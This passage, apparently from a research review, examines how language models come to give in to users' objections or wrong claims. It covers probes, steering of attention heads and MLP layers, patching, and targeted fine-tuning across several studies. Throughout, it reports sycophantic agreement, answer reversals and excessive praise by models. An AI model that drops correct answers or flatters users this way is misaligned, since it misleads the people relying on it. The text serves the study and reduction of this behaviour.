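To steer the model away from giving in, the researchers used the probes' weights as steering vectors with a negative strength. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy and steered the top $k$ together. They also tried random vectors and a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful and not agree with incorrect statements. The table gives the sycophancy rates.

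| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random direction in MLP | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Probe direction in heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the attention heads gave the lowest sycophancy rate in both models. In Llama, it lowered the rate by 27 points, but random vectors also lowered it by 7 to 9 points, so only about 18 of the 27 points are specific to the probe's direction. Steering Llama's MLP layers or residual stream along the probe directions did no better than random vectors. In Gemma, MLP steering slightly increased sycophancy. Steering four of Llama's MLP layers at once cut the accuracy of its first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%, and steering several layers often produced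 incoherent text such as "Einstein, but Einstein...".

The comparison somewhat favoured the heads because the researchers searched over both the number of heads and the steering strength, but mostly steered the residual stream and the MLP layers one layer at a time.

Steering with the head vectors also lowered the rate on two other question sets, though by less. On MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, Gemma's rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% and Llama's from 63.9% to 58.8%. On ARC, a set of science questions, Gemma's rate fell only slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%, while Llama's fell from 53.4% to 46.7%. For Llama on MMLU, the system prompt lowered the rate slightly more than steering did, to 58.3%.

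### How many answers changed

Genadi and colleagues report percentages but not the number of test questions. The percentages fit a test set of 164, about a fifth of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. For example, Gemma's published figures of 52.4% right answers and 40.7% reversals match 86 out of 164 and 35 out of 86. A test set of this size reproduces every result for both models to within about 0.1 percentage points, except MLP steering in Llama. The counts below are inferred from this size and the published percentages.

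| Model and intervention | Right at first | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Right after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 86 | 35 | 19 | 70 |
| Gemma, system prompt | 103 | 42 | 18 | 79 |
| Gemma, heads steered | 90 | 31 | 29 | 88 |
| Llama, none | 85 | 44 | 20 | 61 |
| Llama, system prompt | 96 | 36 | 19 | 79 |
| Llama, heads steered | 84 | 21 | 18 | 81 |

Gemma's improvement consists of four fewer reversals. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the change in its sycophancy rate that runs from a 21-point decrease to an 8-point increase, so the true effect could easily be zero. Steered Gemma got 18 more questions right after the challenge, but 10 of these came from correcting more of its wrong first answers. Its answers also switched between right and wrong slightly more often, 60 times compared with 54 without steering.

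Llama's result is much stronger. Reversals fell from 44 to 21, and the same calculation gives a reduction of 13 to 41 points. The model corrected its own errors about as often as before, so it didn't just become less willing to change its answers. Still, it had 79 right answers after the challenge with the system prompt, almost as many as the 81 with steering.

The size of Llama's gain is less certain because it was smaller in a repeat test reported in the paper's appendix. Genadi and colleagues used the same head-steering settings on a different split of TruthfulQA, with Qwen3-235B as the grader. They label the results as sycophancy rates, but their discussion treats higher figures as better, so these must be accuracies. Llama's accuracy after the challenge rose only from 36.0% to 39.6%, a gain of 6 questions compared with 20 in the earlier test. Gemma's rose from 36.0% to 45.7%, or 16 questions,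 while the accuracy of its first answers rose from 45.1% to 51.2%. The change of grader may explain part of the difference, since Pulipaka and colleagues found that two graders can disagree by more than a factor of two on the same answers.

Head steering therefore probably reduces reversals in Llama, though it is unclear by how much. In Gemma, it seems to improve accuracy more than it reduces reversals.

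That matters for the paper's claim that resisting a user and being truthful depend on different mechanisms. Genadi and colleagues compared their direction with a "truthful direction" that Kenneth Li and colleagues had found in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) for questions where the user doesn't challenge the answer. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction made both first and second answers more accurate but left the sycophancy rate unchanged. Compared head by head, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. They shared about a third of their top 32 heads.

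The negative sign is unsurprising, because one direction points towards giving in and the other towards the truth. The low similarity suggests that the probes found mostly different directions. But the behavioural half of the argument depends on the sycophancy direction reducing reversals in Gemma, and the evidence for that comes from only four questions.

### Did the probes read the apology?

An accuracy of 99.6% is suspiciously high for predicting what a model is about to do. The paper doesn't state at which token position the probes read the activations, but its example data offers a clue. It shows the dinosaur conversation twice, identical up to the second answer, where the model retracts its first answer in one version and keeps it in the other.

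Activations at any position depend only on the tokens up to that point. If the probe data consists of such pairs, both members of a pair have the same activations before the reply, so no probe could beat 50% there. Near-perfect accuracy would have to come from tokens inside the reply, where the apology or the wrong dinosaur is already written. The high accuracy in early layers also fits this explanation, because those layers have done little processing beyond the words. If so, the probes detected retractions already under way, which is much easier than predicting them.

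Even so, the head direction doesn't seem to represent only apologising. In the appendix, steered Gemma still opens its dinosaur reply with "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", but then repeats the correct answer. Steering can also introduce factual errors. Asked about the original colours of Greek and Roman statues, the unsteered model described muted earth tones with some brighter areas, while the steered model wrongly said that most were left whitish.

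Genadi and colleagues also examined where heads in Gemma direct their attention while the model writes its reply, comparing the 32 heads with the highest probe accuracy to the 32 with the lowest. The high-accuracy heads concentrated on the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the low-accuracy heads spread their attention more evenly over the conversation.

They suggest that steering works by reducing attention to the objection. But the steering vector changes a head's output after the head has computed its attention weights, so it can alter attention only in later layers. One would also expect this pattern if the probes were detecting the apology. A probe can easily detect the apology from the output of a head that copies from it, whether or not that head causes the reversal.

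### Why an MLP layer can be readable but not steerable

An MLP layer processes the information that attention heads have moved to its token position, so its output can contain information about the user's objection without affecting the answer. Suppose a layer encodes that the user is unhappy, and later layers use this only to choose a polite tone. A probe could then distinguish unhappy users from satisfied ones, but removing the signal would change the reply's politeness and not its facts.

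Even when an output affects the answer, the probe may find a direction in it that has little effect. Emneby and colleagues showed that a probe can give large weights to directions the model hardly uses. This mistake may be more likely in an MLP layer, whose output has thousands of entries, than in a single head, whose output has at most a few hundred. An MLP layer also combines many neurons, some of which may push towards agreement while others push against it.

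Steering an MLP layer's output is also a poor test of whether that layer causes reversals. Adding a vector to the output is the same as adding it to the residual stream just after the layer, apart from any rescaling the model applies first. A vector added to a head also ends up in the stream. The weak MLP results therefore show only that those particular vectors had little effect.

### Patching heads, then tuning them

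Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, used patching to choose attention heads and then retrained only those. They worked with Llama-2 chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and with Mistral-7B. Each conversation had two versions. In the first, the user ended with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In the second, the user agreed but still asked whether the model was sure. They replaced one head's output in the first version with its value from the second, held all other components fixed, and measured how far the model's preference moved from "Apologies" to "Yes, I'm sure".

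About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. In Llama-2-13B, the largest single effects were 5.1%, from a head in layer 31, and 3.8%, from one in layer 16. Ablating the top heads one after another cut the share of replies with an apology from 100% to 18%, but accuracy after the challenge rose only from 30% to a little over 40%. The search had targeted the apology, and the model evidently still gave many wrong answers without apologizing. Because the search held the other components fixed, it could find only heads that affect the output directly. It would miss a head that detects the objection and passes that information to later components.

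They then trained the selected heads on conversations in which the model defends right answers and corrects wrong ones. The table compares this "pinpoint tuning" with training all parameters of Llama-2-13B on the same data. StrategyQA tests reasoning, GSM8K tests arithmetic, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Measure | Original | All parameters tuned | 64 heads tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 81.1% | 15.9% | 13.3% |
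| StrategyQA accuracy | 64.2% | 60.9% | 65.3% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 33.9% | 25.3% | 35.5% |
| HumanEval accuracy | 23.2% | 18.3% | 20.7% |

Pinpoint tuning damaged general ability far less than full tuning did. The difference was largest in Mistral-7B, where full tuning cut StrategyQA accuracy from 65.8% to 8.2%, while tuning the selected heads raised it slightly.

Pinpoint tuning is a good way to retrain a model, but most of its benefit doesn't depend on finding the right heads. Tuning 64 randomly chosen heads in Llama-2-13B lowered the sycophancy rate to about 26% on average, which was roughly four-fifths of the reduction from tuning the selected heads. LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights throughout the network, lowered the rate to 20.3% and preserved reasoning and arithmetic just as well.

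Chen, Huang and colleagues also tried retraining the MLP layer with the largest direct effect along with the 64 heads. The sycophancy rate rose slightly, to 15.2%, and accuracy before the challenge dropped from 47.0% to 43.6%. They took this as a reason not to retrain MLP layers. But they retrained the entire layer, so the result doesn't rule out a role for a few neurons within it.

The improvement barely extended to agreement with users' opinions. On the tests by Perez and colleagues, the model sided with the user 81.3% of the time after tuning, down from 83.5%.

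### Finding heads by reweighting them

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CauSM*, objected that patching treats heads as independent of one another and requires prompts with an explicit user preference. They froze Llama-2-7B-Chat and learned a set of weights $W$ on the outputs of all its heads together:

$$\min_W\max_{\bar X}\; L(W;X)+\gamma\,\bigl|L(W;X)-L(W;\bar X)\bigr|$$

$L$ is the model's loss on the target answer, $X$ is a prompt containing the user's preference, and $\bar X$ is an altered version of that prompt. The procedure alternates between searching for the alteration that changes the loss most and adjusting the weights so that the model answers well and the alteration has less effect. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the adjustment favors reducing that effect. The learned weights rank the heads by how closely they relate to sycophancy.

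The researchers tested CauSM's ranking on TruthfulQA questions with a hesitant opinion attached, such as "I think the answer is [incorrect answer], but I'm really not sure". The model was right 40.2% of the time, averaged over four wordings. Removing the ten heads that CauSM ranked highest raised this to 47.2%. Removing heads chosen by older methods raised it slightly less, to 45.7% with path patching and 44.7% with probes.

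A second version steers the selected heads instead of removing them. For each head, it subtracts the difference between the activations on the two prompts, scaled by the head's weight. Accuracy rose to 48.1%, and on the worst of the four wordings it rose from 23.2% to 32.5%. With the same settings, accuracy on MMLU after an "Are you sure?" challenge rose from 29.6% to 56.2%, while accuracy on open-ended TruthfulQA rose only from 37.8% to 43.5%.

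Li and colleagues report side effects as changes in next-token prediction, not as scores on reasoning or coding tests. Removing the ten heads lowered the model's average loss from 2.14 to 1.93, but steering raised it to 2.56. That increase is a considerable loss of predictive ability, equivalent to choosing among about 13 equally likely next tokens instead of about 8.5. Removing more than 32 heads also reduced accuracy on the sycophancy questions.

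CauSM's search covered only heads, so its results can't show that heads matter more than MLP layers.

### Heads that carry the opinion and heads that output the answer

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, tested attention heads and MLP layers in the same way. They gave models from four families (Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3) multiple-choice questions, each with a passage arguing for a wrong option. They then replaced the output of one head or one MLP layer at a time with its output from a run with a neutral passage. In every model, one or a few heads in the middle layers restored most of the probability of the right answer, while MLP layers restored much less.

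In Llama-3, a head in layer 17 had the strongest effect. It copies whichever option it attends to, and the persuasive passage shifts its attention from the right option to the promoted one. Heads in earlier layers pick up keywords from the passage and write the signal that causes this shift.

This is the best evidence that heads matter more than MLP layers when a model changes its answer, though a one-sided passage isn't the same as a user's objection. It also exposes a weakness in patching studies. A head that outputs the answer will have a large effect whenever the answer changes, whatever the reason, so a large effect doesn't show that the head is involved in sycophancy.

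*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two roles. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B science questions from MMLU in three prompts. The first contained only the question. The second added a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The third contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, so that the right answer moved from D to B. The output changes from D to B in both modified prompts, but only the second involves sycophancy.

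In Llama, patching the residual stream at the last position began to restore the right answer at around layer 12 for the opinion, but had almost no effect before layer 17 for the swapped letters. The opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before the model retrieves its answer.

Patching individual heads revealed two groups. Heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects whether the opinion or the swapped letters had changed the answer (correlation 0.85), so they probably retrieve answers in general. A few earlier heads had an effect only when there was an opinion. Ablating a small set of these "opinion heads" removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely lowered accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads.

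The opinion heads respond to more than an answer letter. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when the models answered trivia questions without options, and when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. Eight of the ten also matched when the user objected to the model's first answer and proposed another.

It fell to four out of ten when the user only asked "Are you sure?". Some of the heads that contribute to the reversal in this case work against it when the user names an answer. Probes could recover the original right answer from several of these heads after the objection, so Chen, Ying and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress that answer. This inference is reasonable because patching shows that the heads' output works against the right answer, and the probes show that the heads encode it. It also fits with *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah,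 2026), which reports that three modes of sycophancy rely on distinct attention circuitry.

The user in Genadi and colleagues' experiments also objects without naming an alternative, so the heads they steered may belong to this suppressing group. But we can't yet treat the two sets of heads as the same, because the studies used different models and the probes may have selected heads that read the apology.

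Patching a whole layer can't separate the roles of attention heads and MLP layers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) replaced the activations at one late layer of Llama with those from a prompt without an opinion, which cut sycophancy by 36%. The reverse swap induced sycophancy.

### Evidence for MLP neurons

Some attention heads must matter, because only they can move information about the user's objection between token positions, but MLP layers could turn that information into agreement. Two studies from 2026 found strong effects from small groups of neurons, the individual units inside an MLP layer.

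Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, scored each neuron by multiplying two numbers:

$$I_n=c_n\,\Delta a_n$$

Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The number $c_n$ measures how much that vector favours "No" over "Yes", and $\Delta a_n$ is how much the neuron's activation changes between a prompt with a false premise and one with a true premise. In Qwen3-4B, ablating the 50 highest-scoring neurons cut the logit advantage of "No" over "Yes" by 80%.

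When challenged on 30 questions, the smaller Qwen3.5-2B gave in on 11 (36.7%). Ablating 20 neurons reduced this to zero, but the ablated model stopped correcting false claims in single questions. Doubling the activations of 10 of these neurons raised the correction rate from 52% to 88% on 200 TruthfulQA prompts.

The neurons therefore seem to promote disagreement with both the user's claims and the model's own earlier answers. Ablating them gives a perfect sycophancy rate because the model no longer disagrees with what is already in the conversation. This is strong evidence that the neurons affect answer changes, but ablating them is a poor way to fix sycophancy.

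*A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) retrained about 3% of the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, chosen with a probe on sparse autoencoder features, and compared the result with pinpoint tuning of 48 attention heads. The table shows how often the models sided with the user on three of Perez and colleagues' opinion tests, where 50% is neutral.

| Model and test | Original | Heads tuned | Neurons tuned |
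|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, language research | 91.3% | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| 2B, philosophy | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.2% |
| 2B, politics | 50.2% | 50.1% | 79.6% |
| 9B, language research | 98.6% | 98.7% | 83.4% |
| 9B, philosophy | 98.7% | 99.3% | 60.8% |
| 9B, politics | 74.2% | 74.0% | 86.1% |

Training the neurons gave much larger reductions on two of the tests but made political agreement considerably worse. A score of almost exactly 50% could mean that the model now ignores the user's opinion, or that it picks options without regard to the question. O'Brien and colleagues warn that training so few neurons can easily make a model forget other abilities, and they give no reasoning or knowledge scores that would show which explanation is right.

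The comparison with heads is also uneven because the two methods used different training data. Pinpoint tuning trains a model to withstand challenges to its answers, and it had hardly changed Llama-2-13B's results on these opinion tests. The neuron method trained on examples of users stating false beliefs, which is closer to what the tests measure. The difference in results may come more from the training data than from the choice between heads and neurons.

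In larger models, heads and MLP layers probably work together. Pandey ablated 16 MLP layers in Qwen2.5-72B one at a time and found widespread changes in the output of a set of heads linked to both sycophancy and lying. Some layers promoted agreement and others reduced it. Steering or retraining a whole MLP layer could therefore have little effect on sycophancy even if many of its neurons matter, because their contributions may partly cancel.

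## Whether the model detects the user's error, and whether all agreement is alike

A model that accepts a false claim may have no internal signal that the claim is wrong, or it may compute one and agree anyway. Pandey calls the first account "blind agreement" and the second "registered but overridden". "Registered" means only that the activations differ between false and true claims in a way that later layers could use. It doesn't imply awareness or an intention to deceive.

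If the model agrees without detecting the user's error, a wrong claim that it accepts should produce much the same activations as a right one, and training against sycophancy would have to teach it to check claims. If the model does detect the error, a probe should separate false claims from true ones even where the model accepts both, and removing the signal the probe detects should make the model agree more often. Training could then also change how often the model agrees without changing that signal much.

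Neither account covers cases where the model has no reliable answer of its own. Its output would have been a guess anyway, so agreeing with the user need not override anything. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) matters here because it measures how conformity varies with the model's uncertainty.

### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey studied twelve open-weight models from five labs, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy prompts, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" The answer is wrong in half of the prompts. In a separate task on different trivia questions, the model judges whether a statement is true or false, and the prompt includes no user opinion.

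For each task, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how differently they respond to wrong and right answers at the last token of the prompt:

$$w_{l,h}=\bigl\|W_O^{(l,h)}\,(\bar v_{l,h}^{\text{wrong}}-\bar v_{l,h}^{\text{right}})\bigr\|$$

Here $\bar v_{l,h}$ is the average of what head $h$ in layer $l$ collects from other positions, and $W_O^{(l,h)}$ is the matrix that turns it into the vector the head adds to the residual stream. The score is the length of the difference between the two averages. In a model with $N$ heads, Pandey compared the top $\sqrt N$ from each ranking, where two unrelated rankings would share about one head. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of the top 15 were the same for both tasks. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

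Some overlap is to be expected, since both tasks involve judging whether a claim is correct. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that required no judgement of correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 heads to 5. With heads ranked by patching instead, the two tasks shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Pandey then set the output of the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. Agreement with wrong claims rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual judgements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore normally reduce agreement. They carry a signal that the claim is wrong, and the deference must come from other components. Pandey's conclusion that the heads that detect a false statement also "drive agreement with it" obscures this, because setting the output of such heads to zero would have reduced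 agreement.

Projecting out the difference-of-means direction between wrong and right claims had a similar effect. Gemma-2-27B went from accepting 10.5% of wrong claims to accepting all of them.

One experiment seems to suggest the opposite. Pandey switched off every attention head and then restored the shared ones in order of rank. With one head restored, Phi-4 agreed with 41% of wrong claims, compared with 1% for the intact model. But a network with one working head out of 1,600 can hardly process the question, so this is weak evidence about what the head does in normal use.

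Silencing the heads left Gemma-2-2B's accuracy unchanged, which is evidence that they do more than prepare the model to answer "no". That was a possibility because the direction Pandey found points towards words such as "neither" and "none" at one end and "yep" and "agreed" at the other. If the heads only promoted negative answers, silencing them should also have turned many "false" verdicts into "true" ones. The result also means that the model can judge statements without these heads, even though Pandey selected them partly for their response to false statements. Other heads may be able to take over, since path patching in the same model showed that nearly the same connections mattered in both tasks.

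### Does the signal appear when the model gives in?

Pandey's ranking compares wrong claims with right ones, but it doesn't compare the wrong claims a model accepts with those it rejects. Gemma-2-2B rejected 72% of the wrong claims, and those alone could account for the average difference between wrong and right claims. The main result is therefore compatible with a model that detects and rejects some errors but doesn't detect the rest.

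Qwen3-8B is more informative here because it accepted every wrong claim in Pandey's test. A probe trained on its activations to separate users' wrong claims from their right ones still distinguished false statements from true ones in the other task, with an AUROC of 0.85. This is the clearest support for the account in which the model registers the user's error but that signal is overridden.

But Qwen3-8B is also the exception to the silencing result, because zeroing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. Pandey compared logits before and after silencing in six models, and the other five shifted towards agreement. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on factual judgements was 50% with or without the heads, the score a model would get by always giving the same verdict. The signal can be read in this model, but its role in the answer is unclear.

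In the largest models, the shared heads account for only part of the behaviour. Patching them restored about 13% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt in both Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, while patching random heads restored less than 1%. Pandey calls the heads sufficient but not necessary because mean ablation had no clear effect at this scale, but "sufficient" overstates the result, since about 87% of the difference remains unexplained.

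### The signal after training against sycophancy

Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B start from the same base weights and differ in their later training. Agreement with wrong claims fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, but the number of shared heads in the top 72 only fell from 57 to 51. Removing the error direction raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and by 27 points in the newer one.

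Pandey ran a more controlled test by training models with direct preference optimisation. Agreement with wrong claims fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The AUROC of probes trained on the sycophancy prompts and tested on the true-or-false task changed by less than 0.03. Training the models on shuffled preferences changed it even less. The signal can also persist when sycophancy increases. Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original, yet its two head rankings were as strongly correlated as the original's.

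Pandey writes that alignment training "masks but does not remove" the circuit. The surviving heads carry evidence against the user's claim, which is worth keeping, so their survival doesn't mean that a hidden source of sycophancy remains. Removing the direction has a larger effect in Llama-3.3-70B than in the older model, which suggests that the newer model relies more on the signal. Greater reliance can't explain the whole improvement, because without the direction the newer model still agreed with only about 30% of wrong claims, while the older model agreed with about 50%.

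### What a late override involves

*When Truth Is Overridden* examines sycophancy layer by layer. Seven models with about 7 billion parameters answered MMLU multiple-choice questions, each with a user's wrong opinion attached, and chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. This figure includes questions that the models couldn't answer on their own. Two of the seven, OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B, are older models that were probably guessing on many of the questions. Chen and colleagues, who traced sycophancy to "opinion heads", kept only questions that Llama-3.1-8B still answered correctly after they swapped the options. A wrong opinion could flip the model's answer on 32.8% of these.

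*When Truth Is Overridden* uses the logit lens to follow the model's decision across layers. This method applies the network's final conversion into token scores to the residual stream at earlier layers, as if the computation had stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B, no option had a clear lead in the first ten layers. The right answer then pulled ahead if the user had given no opinion. When the user had given one, their answer began to gain around layer 16 and dominated from about layer 19.

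In the runs with an opinion, the opinion prevented the right answer from ever building up a strong lead. "Override" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that the model first settles on the right answer and then discards it. The model could still have an error signal of the kind Pandey describes, since the logit lens shows only information that the network has already put into a form it can convert into tokens.

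The patching experiment in the same paper can't show when the override happens. It swapped activations at the layer where the two kinds of prompt differed most, which in Llama-3.1-8B was the last of 32. By then the answer is almost complete, so the swap mainly copies that answer from one run to the other.

Pandey also used the logit lens and reported a "detect-then-override" pattern in small models, based on the gap in scores between prompts where the model resisted and prompts where it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap peaked at layer 19 of 26 and more than halved by the end. But a large gap in the middle layers means the two groups of prompts already differed there. If the model had detected the error in both groups and overridden it in one, their scores should have been similar at first and separated later.

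A bare "Are you sure?" may work differently from a stated opinion. Chen and colleagues report that certain heads suppress the model's original answer after this challenge. These heads are the closest match to a model that holds the right answer and overrides it, but they could be copying that answer from the model's first reply, which is still in the conversation.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests a broader explanation. Models have to revise their answers in light of information in the prompt, and factual sycophancy may be the same process with too much weight on the user's position. Chen and colleagues' comparison of Llama-3.1-8B before and after its chat training fits this explanation well. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were already among the top ten in the base model, where the "opinion" was only an inserted sentence giving a wrong answer. The ten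 strongest heads in the trained model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. The heads that retrieve answers hardly changed.

If this explanation is right, the model weighs context crudely. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, a user's claim to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4%, while "I believe" produced noticeably more agreement than "they believe". The explanation also implies that removing the opinion heads is risky, because a model needs to accept a user's correction when the user is right.

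### Shared heads, separate directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes for false statements mostly fail to detect sycophantic answers. This suggests that sycophancy does not involve one general signal for falsehood. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe for one kind generally worked on the others, but on answers that the model had changed to match a user's stated belief, AUROC was only about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

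Chat training seems to widen the separation. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A probe trained on all the data did well on every kind, including sycophancy. So a common direction exists, although training a probe on one kind of data doesn't recover it.

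This is consistent with Pandey's finding of shared heads, because one head can write different vectors in different situations. Suppose a head's output changes by (3, 0) between true and false statements, and by (0, 3) between two kinds of opinion. Both changes have length 3, so a ranking by length puts the head near the top for both tasks. Ablating the head would remove both changes, but a probe or steering vector built from one would miss the other, because the two are at right angles.

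Similarity between directions is itself easy to misjudge. The usual measure, cosine similarity, treats every direction in the activation space equally, although activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b)=\frac{a^\top\Sigma\,b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma\,a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma\,b}}$$

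A low cosine between two probes is poor evidence that they detect different things. For example, two hypothetical probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the cosine weighted by these variances is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, and the two probes would rank examples almost identically. In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

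Pandey's probes transferred between sycophancy and false statements, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey attributes Ying and colleagues' weaker results to probes that overfit details of one task, and recommends differences of means instead. But Pandey's own figures also came from a logistic regression on the residual stream. A difference in the data is a more likely explanation, since Pandey's probes detect whether a claim in the prompt is false, while Ying and colleagues' probes read the model's reply and detect whether it has changed its answer to suit the user.

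### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and praise for the user. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the models could answer correctly, and built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, the vectors for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity had dropped to 0.07 by layer 25. The praise vector stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

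The split between the two kinds of agreement is evidence that the model registers errors, because both replies can simply repeat the user's answer and differ only in whether that answer is right. But the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim on these questions, so the researchers must have supplied the examples of such agreement. The vectors therefore show how the network represents a reply that endorses an error, which may not be what happens when the model gives in by itself.

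Steering one behaviour largely left the others unchanged. Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0 point. But part of this independence comes from the test, because subtracting the vector for genuine agreement could hardly reduce sycophantic agreement when its rate was already close to zero.

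The harder TruthfulQA test avoids that problem because 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's unsteered answers agreed with a user's false claim. Steering along the sycophantic agreement vector still changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed the next most affected behaviour. For the genuine agreement vector, the ratio was 2.9. The behaviours therefore remain separable, though less cleanly than in the arithmetic examples.

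A model that stops accepting false claims may still flatter its users. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise is about the quality of users' work. A model can overrate an essay without changing its position on anything, so a test for reversed answers would miss this kind of praise.

### Facts and opinions

When the user states an opinion, there may be no error to detect. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether giving in on opinions resembles giving in on facts. In the factual conversations, the model corrects a false claim and the user pushes back. In the opinion conversations, the model takes a neutral position and the user pushes it to agree. The researchers trained probes on each kind of conversation to distinguish replies that gave in from replies that held firm, then tested each probe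 on the other kind. The table gives AUROC.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |

Factual and opinion sycophancy look much alike in Gemma and fairly distinct in Llama. The steering vectors show the same pattern as the probes, with a cosine between the factual and opinion vectors of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Across the range of steering strengths, the opinion vector moved Llama's opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, but the factual vector moved it by only 19.

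Baez and colleagues took the activations from the end of the finished reply, so the probes could detect the words the model used to give in. Gemma may simply use similar phrases in both kinds of conversation, while Llama may use different phrases in each. Wording is less likely to explain the steering results, which depend on how the vectors affect new replies.

Pandey's results for opinions look clearer. Many of the same heads ranked highly for false claims and for contested opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but the directions for the two were nearly at right angles, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. Silencing the heads common to all the tasks changed agreement with opinions only slightly, increasing or decreasing it depending on the model.

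This need not contradict the strong alignment that Baez and colleagues found in Gemma, because the two studies compare different things. Pandey's factual direction separates wrong claims from right ones, a distinction that doesn't apply to matters of taste. Baez and colleagues' vectors separate giving in from holding firm, and a model can do either on both facts and matters of taste. A model could therefore have distinct signals for factual errors and opinions, and still give in to both through similar activity.

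### Using a vector on another kind of sycophancy

Researchers often call any of these vectors a "sycophancy direction". What one captures depends on the examples behind it.

| Study | Examples compared | What the difference captures |
|---|---|---|
| Pandey | Wrong user claims and right ones | Evidence that the claim is wrong |
| Ying and colleagues | Answers changed to suit the user and answers kept | Whether the model gave in on a fact |
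| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Replies that endorse a false claim and replies that don't | Agreement combined with falsehood |
| Baez and colleagues | Replies that give in and replies that hold firm | Giving in, on facts or on opinions |

The correct sign for steering depends on the direction used. Subtracting a vector built from replies that give in to the user should reduce sycophancy, but subtracting Pandey's direction should usually increase it, because that direction points towards "this claim is wrong".

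A vector that works on one kind of sycophancy needs to be tested separately on every other kind, in each model. Baez and colleagues' factual vector would be a reasonable substitute for the opinion vector in Gemma-3-12B but a poor one in Llama-3.1-8B. Jain and colleagues point out that two models with the same overall sycophancy score may need different fixes.

A vector built from several kinds of examples partly overlaps with the vector for each kind, which helps explain why broad sycophancy vectors often work. In Llama, a combined vector reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14%. Applying the two vectors separately reduced them to 9% and 7%. Some of that advantage arises simply because Baez and colleagues could tune two strengths instead of one.

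Steering with a sycophancy vector also does not necessarily make a model more truthful when no user is pressuring it. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, but the sycophancy direction reduced it.

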